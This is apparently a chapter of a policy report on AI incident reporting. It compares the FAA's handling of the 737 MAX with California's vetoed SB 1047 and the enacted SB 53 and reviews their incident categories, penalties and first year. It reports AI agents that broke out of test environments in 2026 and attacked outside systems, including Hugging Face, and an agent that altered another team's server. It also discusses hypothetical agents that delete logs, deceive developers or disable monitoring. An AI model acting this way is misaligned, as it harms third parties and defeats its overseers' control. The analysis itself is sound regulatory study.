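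Within two days, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. The FAA announced on the evening of 12 March that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed the agency that the two flight paths matched, and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

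Steve Dickson, who had since become head of the FAA, defended the delay at a hearing in December 2019. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed its emergency directive was sufficient. Dickson also said the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash. The committee's staff rejected this defence because he later confirmed in writing that the FAA had known a bad sensor reading had triggered MCAS and had already decided that the software needed redesigning. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the FAA had "rolled the dice", according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

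Within five weeks of the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had a report and an analysis of the risk, and it had the legal power to ground the plane. But it only reminded pilots of the existing procedure and waited for Boeing to fix the software. An AI regulator with the power to shut down a system could fail in the same way if it defers to the developer or demands near-certainty before acting. Foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, which is a reason to give more than one authority the power to intervene.

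The grounding also gave people time to look for other faults. In November 2018 a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that a fix might take about six weeks, but the aircraft had been grounded for 18 months when the committee's staff finished their report in September 2020. In that time Boeing and the FAA had dealt with wires that ran too close together, debris in fuel tanks and a separate software fault that could also have pushed the nose down without a pilot's command.

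### When publishing information changes behaviour

ASRS sends its findings to people who can correct a hazard. Many disclosure laws work less directly, by making a company publish information and leaving customers, investors or neighbours to put pressure on it. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) examined when this approach works by comparing eight American disclosure systems.

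They describe an "action cycle" in which a company publishes information, and people notice it, understand it and change what they do. The company then has to notice that change and find it worthwhile to improve. Even accurate information therefore has little effect unless it fits into decisions that people already make and their response matters to the managers.

| What organisations disclose | What changed | Main reason |
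|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County | Hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness | Diners see the grade in the window when they choose, and low grades cost revenue |
| Releases of toxic chemicals | Manufacturers reduced total releases, though some may have switched to unlisted chemicals | Managers feared for their companies' reputations |
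| Company finances | Investment choices and corporate governance improved, though some companies hid liabilities | Investors have money at stake and may pay experts to read the figures |
| Nutrition labels | Companies sold more healthy products, but some dieters bought low-fat food that was high in calories | Labels are there at the moment of purchase, but many shoppers do not understand them |
| Medical errors in hospitals | Little | Errors are hard to define and to detect, and patients rarely choose a hospital by its record |
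| Hazardous substances at work | Little | Workers often cannot change jobs or conditions |

An AI developer's safety framework is more like the hospital reports than the restaurant grades. People choose a chatbot for its price and usefulness, few of them will read a long technical document, and there is no agreed scale for comparing frameworks. Outsiders rarely see the failures. The chemical companies are a more hopeful precedent, because they promised large reductions nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. A developer that knows it must publish its safeguards may also improve them beforehand to avoid embarrassment.

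*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the research to eighteen policies, some of them international, and found such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. According to a review of their work by the law professor Ryan Bubb, they found that disclosure "has failed time and again", which they attribute mainly to people's dislike of making careful decisions about everything. This is a strong objection to a law that relies on the public to read safety frameworks, but a weaker one to incident reporting, because officials can read the reports as part of their job.

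Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, advise governments to consider alternatives to disclosure if there is no agreed way to measure the risk, if nobody can explain it clearly, or if the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee disclosure. They suggest that a ban may be better where people's varied responses to information would leave an unacceptable hazard in place, as with mercury in food. There is currently no agreed way to measure severe AI risks, which favours either stricter rules or public investment in measurement. Incident reports would help improve measurement.

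They also warn that disclosure systems become less effective over time. Companies learn to improve the published number without improving what it measures, and hospitals that must report only some aspects of patient safety may let unreported risks grow. A reporting law for AI would therefore need regular revision even if its first version worked well.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Aviation has so many potential reporters that when NASA removes a pilot's name and airline from an account of a missed altitude, nobody will know which of thousands of flights it describes. SB 53 covers only a handful of companies, so a reader could often identify the developer from the kind of model or the date, and anonymity might protect nobody. ASRS also protects individuals, whereas AI laws mostly require reports from companies, which have investors to reassure. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident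 Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a frank report would also be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Limited immunity could reduce companies' fear of this, but the public gives up much less by promising not to punish a pilot's honest mistake than by promising not to punish a company whose model has damaged other people's systems.

The small number of developers also has an advantage, because a regulator could know each of them well and warn them all in an afternoon, which nobody could do for the airlines in 1974. The danger is that the regulator becomes as close to them as the committee's staff believed the FAA had become to Boeing.

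Aviation analysts also sort reports with a taxonomy refined over decades. There are no standards for AI incidents, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Three American agencies published definitions of control incidents and near misses only in October 2026, in voluntary guidance. If one company records "unauthorised access" where another records "unexpected tool use", an analyst may not see that both have the same problem. Matias and Zhang also argue that the reinforcement learning used to train many models gives those models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. Investigators who question an AI agent about its own conduct therefore can't assume that its answers are honest, a problem they don't have with a flight recorder.

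Airliners change slowly. Regulators first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative, so a lesson about one aircraft can be useful for decades. AI companies often replace their leading models within months. A year-long investigation, like the one into the Lion Air crash, might explain the failure of a model that nobody uses any more. Its findings would still matter if the cause was a training method or a habit of granting agents too many permissions, since developers carry those over from one model to the next, but they would matter much less if the fault was specific to the old model.

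AI models can be repaired much faster than aircraft. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user within hours. Deciding that the developer must do so is harder. The United States has no AI regulator with an established power to withdraw a model, as the FAA can ground an aircraft. The European Commission has some powers under the AI Act to restrict or withdraw models, but far less experience using them than the FAA has with grounding aircraft. Even a regulator with full authority could withdraw only the copies it could reach. An airliner has to land somewhere, but a developer can't recall a model it has released for anyone to download.

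## California's SB 1047: a duty to prevent catastrophe, vetoed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but it would also have gone much further than the disclosure rules California later adopted by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it in August, with final votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

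### What the final bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor applied to "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Because both conditions had to hold, cheaper computing would have let developers train larger models without being covered. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute figure every year, but it could not have lowered the cost figure. A company that adapted somebody else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

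SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally or recklessly. The definition excluded harm from information that ordinary people could easily find elsewhere.

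| Provision | What the developer had to do | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Before training, write down how it would test for and prevent critical harm, then follow the plan and publish a redacted copy | Disclosure, with a duty to keep the promise |
| Reasonable care | Take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Restraint |
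| Shutdown capability | Before training, be able to halt the training and every copy of the model under its control | Restraint |
| Assessment | Before release, test whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests | Information for later checks |
| Release ban | Not release the model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Restraint |
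| Audit | From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report | Verification |
| Incident report | Tell the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Whistleblower protection | Let employees and contractors take concerns to the state without retaliation, even if the company had broken no law | Disclosure |

The bill would have required developers to report an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Examples included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, or somebody stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The agent that changed settings on another team's server might still have gone unreported, since its developer could argue that a botched database cleanup didn't increase the risk of mass casualties. An agent that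 broke out of a test network and attacked other companies would have met the test more easily.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue over any violation and ask a court to order the developer to stop. But the main fine applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

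### Whether it was a capability cap

SB 1047 did not cap a model's compute or capability. Its 10^26 compute threshold only determined which developers owed the duties, and a developer that met them could have trained a model a hundred times larger. The bill also did not require a licence. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), four supporters of the bill pointed out that no company would need a government agency's permission to train or deploy a model.

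The release ban could still have worked like a cap on a particular model. If a model could help people make a biological weapon, its developer could not lawfully have released it until a safeguard reliably prevented this. The ban also covered use inside the company for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a developer could not have avoided it by keeping a dangerous model private and using it to work on the company's own software.

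The developer would have initially judged whether a risk was unreasonable, subject to a court's final decision. But the state might not have known enough to go to court in time. The developer's first signed statement about a model's risks would have been due within 30 days after the model's first release or use, so it could have arrived when the model was already public. To stop a release, the Attorney General would have had to learn of the danger from an incident during training or testing, from a whistleblower, or by asking for the company's unredacted protocol.

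### Enforcement before harm or liability after it

Anthropic (2024) made the criticism most relevant to the iterative view. On 23 July 2024, it told an Assembly committee that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it substantially. The bill at that stage would have required testing that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, created a state office called the Frontier Model Division to develop guidance, and allowed the state to seek large penalties before anything had gone wrong.

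Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It argued that a state office with no experience building such models could easily require the wrong things and so lock companies into poor methods. Its letter called for "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement".

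Under Anthropic's alternative, each developer would decide what to put in its safety protocol and publish it. Before any harm, the state could act only against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted AI developers, which can train their models to refuse, with laptop makers, which courts do not hold responsible for a terrorist's plans because they have no realistic way to prevent them.

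This approach would let companies improve their methods without waiting for officials to approve each change, and would give them a financial reason to do so. But this kind of liability begins only after mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, and no company can pay out more than it owns. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting honest sceptics "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in" at their own peril, but other people would bear much of the risk.

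Legislators then met many of Anthropic's requests. They dropped the Frontier Model Division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and narrowed the penalties that applied before harm. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before harm occurred, and that the audit rules could distract from the most important safety questions.

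In its August letter, Anthropic also warned that if a law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It wanted a stronger incentive as well, such as liability, insurance or private regulators. It added that prescriptive rules might make more sense in as little as two to three years, once people had established better practices. By that estimate, such rules could have made sense from August 2026.

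Meta made the argument about immature science more bluntly. Its deputy chief privacy officer wrote that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", Fortune (2024) reported. The bill's timetable partly supported this objection, because yearly audits would have begun in January 2026 while the state had until January 2027 to issue rules for auditors. But a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of similar developers. The standard could therefore have risen as the industry learned, though this comparison would not have protected the public if those developers were all equally careless.

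The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) raised a problem that also affects disclosure laws. The July version of the bill required company officers to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the documents less informative. It cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain level. The final bill did not mention perjury, but any law that punishes omissions gives companies some reason to publish too much.

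### The case for the bill and the case for federal rules

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed the supporters' letter with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that large developers had already promised many of the same measures. They cited Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let a company regulate itself.

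They also described the bill as light because it relied on companies to assess their own risks. That is in tension with what Bengio wrote in Fortune a week later, when he argued that society cannot let companies "grade their own homework". Under SB 1047, companies would still have assessed themselves first, but an auditor would have checked their work and the Attorney General could have challenged their assessments in court.

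OpenAI opposed the bill mainly because state rather than federal agencies would enforce it. OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that separate state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply is broadly fair, since OpenAI objected to the states' role rather than to particular safety measures. Several Democrats in Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

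The case for federal rules is strong if Congress is likely to pass them. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might best handle national security but doubted that Congress would act in time, and Bengio and colleagues called Congress gridlocked. Congress had still not passed any national AI regulation when KQED (2025) reported on SB 53 in September 2025.

No court had to decide whether companies could have escaped SB 1047 by leaving California. Supporters said the bill covered every developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such condition, and that American law generally presumes a state's laws apply only within its borders.

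### Models that anyone can download

Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's working group, became the bill's best-known critic on behalf of open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Li (2024) published her objections in Fortune on 6 August. According to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*, she argued that developers should not be responsible for every misuse of their models because they cannot foresee them all, and that a compulsory off switch would make programmers reluctant to build on a model that somebody else could turn off. She also feared the bill would harm university researchers, who depend on access to models they could not afford to train.

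The law professor Mark Lemley explained in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that a company that has released its code cannot track what other people change or make sure that an off switch works. Legislators addressed part of this problem by limiting the shutdown requirement to models "controlled by a developer", which excluded copies on other people's computers.

The final bill would still have made release harder for open models than for closed ones. Before training, a developer would have had to describe how its tests would account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard after discovering a problem, but one that publishes the weights has to anticipate the problem before release. Li saw this as a reason to fear the bill, and Bengio saw it as a reason to support it. Bengio gave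 the example of an open model that the developer could not take back, even though people were using it on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of the developer's terms.

Both points matter for iterative safety. Many more people can find faults in an open model, but nobody can impose a correction on every copy. The case for checks before release is therefore stronger for an open model capable of critical harm than for a closed one, even though the checks burden its developer more.

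### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, called for safety protocols and "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors, and rejected the view that a state has no role. He did not mention the bill's audits, shutdown capability, incident reports or release ban. The message is therefore poor evidence that he preferred disclosure to enforcement.

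Some of Governor Newsom's reasons for the veto concerned iteration. He called AI "a technology still in its infancy", said methods of preventing catastrophe were evolving rapidly, and wanted rules that could keep pace. The bill already had some of this flexibility. Companies would have written their own protocols and reviewed them every year, and the state would have updated its guidance and the compute threshold annually. The bill's general duty of reasonable care would also have gone out of date more slowly than a list of required tests.

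Newsom's demand for evidence is harder to satisfy. He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but did not explain what finding would justify one. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had described the bill's targets as models so advanced that none was yet known to exist. Nobody could have observed such models fail, so the only evidence available was trends, theory and tests on weaker models. Newsom did not say in his veto message whether such evidence could ever be enough.

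Newsom separately argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This was a real weakness, and the state agency could not have repaired it because the $100 million condition was fixed, but it is an argument for a law that covers more models. Newsom also complained that the bill was too broad because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Senator Wiener's office protested that the veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far.

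Newsom wanted the law to consider whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Such a rule would spare a large model that only suggests recipes, but it could also miss dangers that arise before anyone has decided how to use a model. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems, although nobody had deployed them in a high-risk setting. The main reason to attach duties to the model as well as to its uses is that the same general-purpose model can suggest recipes for one user and search for software flaws for another.

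Newsom's remaining reason was economic. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and warned against curtailing innovation, but he did not estimate what the bill would cost them. Anthropic, which would have had to comply, had told him five weeks earlier that the burden was probably feasible for companies like itself. Its view does not establish what the bill would have cost investors and smaller firms that build on large models, who were among those who complained most.

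### From a duty of care to a duty to disclose

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced the expert working group whose report later recommended laws that generate evidence. Fortune noted at the time that Li, the group's most prominent member, had been a vocal opponent of the bill. Wiener told KQED that he wrote his next bill, SB 53, to align with the group's findings.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He recalled a worry that companies would have to comply with precise tests that would quickly go out of date. That worry fits the July 2024 version of the bill better than the one Newsom vetoed, since Anthropic had noted in its August letter that the details of each protocol were up to the company.

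SB 53 kept the published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It left out the general duty of reasonable care, the release ban, the shutdown capability and the compulsory audits. It gave companies 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours, the same change Anthropic had requested in July 2024. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that required transparency rather than regulatory control, and reports that Newsom has since asked state agencies how California might require a "kill switch".

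## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and confidential incident reports

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, but SB 53 refers to such care only in its opening findings, where the Legislature writes that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The binding text, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mostly requires companies to produce documents, publish some of them and send others to the state. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

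| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At or before the release of a new or substantially changed model | The public, apart from redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | A few officials at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
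| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, which may pass it to other parts of government |
| Urgent warning | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |

Most of these duties depend on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion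 or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. A model that stole $900 million in one incident and hurt nobody would not meet the $1 billion threshold.

### The published framework

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous capability, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights against theft. It must also explain how the company reviews the risks before using a model extensively for its own work, even if the model is never released, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

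SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to safety but lets it decide what to promise. One developer could promise to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, while another could promise to consider appropriate measures. Both have described an approach, but only the first promise is specific enough for anyone to tell whether it was broken. The state can fine a company for departing from its own framework but would find it much harder to fine one for writing vaguely, so a cautious lawyer will advise vagueness. Competition for customers and staff may give companies that want to look careful a reason to be specific. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

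Companies may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without giving it away, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, and the Attorney General may be able to obtain the full text in an investigation.

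### Reports at release and summaries of internal use

When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the other steps it took under its framework, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did.

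A system card can serve as this report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February for a model that writes software, shows how informative such a document can be. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, its framework's level for models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but the model was its first to pass the thresholds on all three of its tests, which covered hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. The model scored 90% on the web test, against 87% for its predecessor. OpenAI also described the tests' weaknesses, including the simulated network's lack of the active defences that a well-protected target would have.

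An outside expert can learn a good deal from that. But the results are OpenAI's own, and the Act did little to bring about their publication, because OpenAI was already issuing system cards in 2025. The Legislature's findings acknowledged that the major developers had begun publishing frameworks voluntarily. For them, the law added a legal duty to continue and a penalty for misleading statements. It could change much more for a new or less forthcoming developer.

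A company does not have to produce a release report for a model it keeps to itself, because the Act counts a model as deployed only once a third party can use it. Giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. This limit is significant because a company can use an unreleased model for months on its own software and research. The confidential summaries for Cal OES are meant to cover that period. They must summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the Act does not say what the assessment must test. A company that tested only whether its model could help with biological weapons could send a truthful summary that contained nothing about an agent's tendency to cross network boundaries.

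The three-month interval is also long for internal use. If a company starts using a new model internally in the first week of January, Cal OES may not receive the summary until the end of March, and by then agents running on the model may have completed thousands of tasks. The Act does not require Cal OES to approve the internal use beforehand or reply to the summary afterwards.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

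The Act limits critical safety incidents to four kinds of event, each with its own condition:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out of the company, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

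The conditions exclude many events that an engineer would want to investigate. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and the developer notices two days later. Nobody has been hurt, so the developer owes no incident report. In September somebody uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft now belongs to the first category, and the developer has 15 days from discovering this to tell Cal OES. With a report in March, the state could have warned hospitals six months before the attack. An earlier version of the bill might have required that report, because legislators added the condition of death or bodily injury in late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide to the Act.

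The second category most naturally means harm on the scale given in the definition, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion lost. A company might report smaller harm out of caution, but it would have a good argument that it didn't have to. The Act doesn't define "loss of control", the term used in the third category. But if an agent shut down another company's servers for a week and cost it $20 million, the third category wouldn't cover the incident under any definition of the term, because nobody was injured.

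The fourth category, deception by a model, is the closest SB 53 comes to near-miss reporting, because it is the only one that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. An agent that deleted its activity logs during ordinary work to hide its actions from engineers might qualify, but the same behavior in a test built to tempt it into deleting logs would not. That exclusion is sensible because researchers often provoke deception deliberately, and Cal OES would otherwise receive a report for every successful experiment. The developer must also find that the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. Two honest engineers could read the same logs and disagree about that, and a developer that dislikes publicity may side with the one who sees no such increase.

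The earlier example of an agent changing settings on a second server falls outside all four categories, because the agent hurt nobody and didn't try to hide anything. In September 2026, the news outlet CalMatters described the law's reporting threshold as high. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that no disclosure rule was triggered even when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

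The 24-hour duty applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already belong to one of the four categories. Two of those require somebody to have been hurt or killed, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. Only the fourth, deception, can trigger the duty before any harm has occurred. If a developer learned that thieves were about to use stolen weights against a hospital, and nobody had yet been injured, SB 53 would not require it to warn anyone, although other laws might.

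The deadlines, including the 15-day limit, also run from discovery, so they do not limit how long an incident can go undetected. A company with poor monitoring may never discover an incident, and the Act sets no minimum standard for monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had left their test environment.

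### Who learns about an incident, and when

A report to Cal OES must contain the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to explain the cause, provide logs or describe the repair. Such a report completes the second step of the feedback loop but gives the state little material for the third.

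Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal that Cal OES describes on its page about the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Public reports matter because the victim of an AI agent's attack may notice it before the developer does. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. The Act sets no deadline for a review and doesn't specify what should follow.

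Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list does not include other developers. If one company found that a common method of training agents taught them to disable monitoring, the law would not require anyone to warn a competitor using the same method, which is much the same reason the TWA pilots in 1974 had no warning.

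SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's Public Records Act, which journalists and citizens use to request official documents. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is persuasive while a flaw remains unrepaired, because a description of how an agent escaped could show others how to repeat it. But the exemption has no expiry date, and the reasoning is much less persuasive a year after the repair.

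Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, as it did for pilots, but SB 53 protects companies much less than NASA protects pilots, because Cal OES keeps the company's name on the report and may send it to other agencies. SB 53 punishes a company for failing to report an incident, not for having one, but an honest report could still help the state build a case under another law.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If it issues the first report that day and a developer discovers an incident on 2 January, the developer has until 17 January to notify Cal OES. The next annual report is due on 1 January 2028, so the public may wait almost a year to learn about the incident. If Cal OES hasn't finished its review by the end of 2027, the incident may not appear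 until the following report.

If a summary appeared a year after an incident, legislators would be reading about the failures of systems that companies had mostly replaced. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of task AI can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. If the best agents could complete a 16-hour task (two working days) about half the time when the incident happened, the best agents when the summary appeared could complete a 128-hour task (more than three working weeks) at the same success rate. At the slower seven-month doubling that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, the length would still more than triple.

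Cal OES would know within 15 days, so the state could still act early. But outside researchers, customers and rival companies might recognise the same fault elsewhere, and the delay in publishing the summary keeps them from learning of it in time. They may not learn much from the summary even then, because a count without identifying detail would not help an engineer repair anything.

Cal OES may also accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's own if they are at least substantially equivalent. A company that chose to follow the federal rules might not have to send its reports to California at all. The Act allows this because one good report to a federal agency may be more useful than two forms, but California would then depend on that agency to share what it learned.

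### Penalties and the power to intervene

A large frontier developer may have to pay a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty. A company that made a misleading statement reasonably and in good faith has a defence, but the Act gives no such defence for breaking the framework.

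A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large. It would have little effect on the richest developers, and SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been at least ten times higher for any covered model. Fines for several violations could add up, and an official finding that a company had misled the public might cost it more in lost business than the fine. The Act also requires incident reports from frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but sets no fine for withholding them.

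SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES to inspect a model, demand activity logs or order a company to stop using a system. It gives public bodies documents but few means of verifying them. The Act also protects employees who report violations or serious dangers, and their reports may be the state's best chance of learning that a document is false.

In 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta used the wider powers he has under other laws. Around the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information about cybersecurity incidents, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The heading of its complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered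 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. SB 53's penalty section mentions neither remedy.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office also says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions". OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to work with the Attorney General. No court has tested either account yet, but eleven months after the transparency law took effect, the Attorney General was relying on a subpoena and a lawsuit to find out what had happened inside a company the law covers.

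### What the first year revealed

Cal OES has opened its portal, but its page about the Act gives no count of reports received. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's catalogue entry for the *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Outsiders have therefore gone all of 2026 without an official figure for critical safety incidents in California.

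Even a published figure of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to notice what happened, or that serious events fell outside the four categories. Cal OES may also receive so few reports that it can learn only from the details in each one, and the Act requires very little detail.

The best available measure of disclosure quality dates from before SB 53 took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal, fell from an average of 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Scores were lower in categories such as data sources, computing resources and effects after release. The fall supports the Legislature's view that voluntary disclosure was unreliable. Later scores would be an imperfect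 measure of the Act's effect, because the Act doesn't require companies to disclose their training data or how much computing power they used, so a developer could comply fully and still score poorly.

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to keep models with High cybersecurity capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

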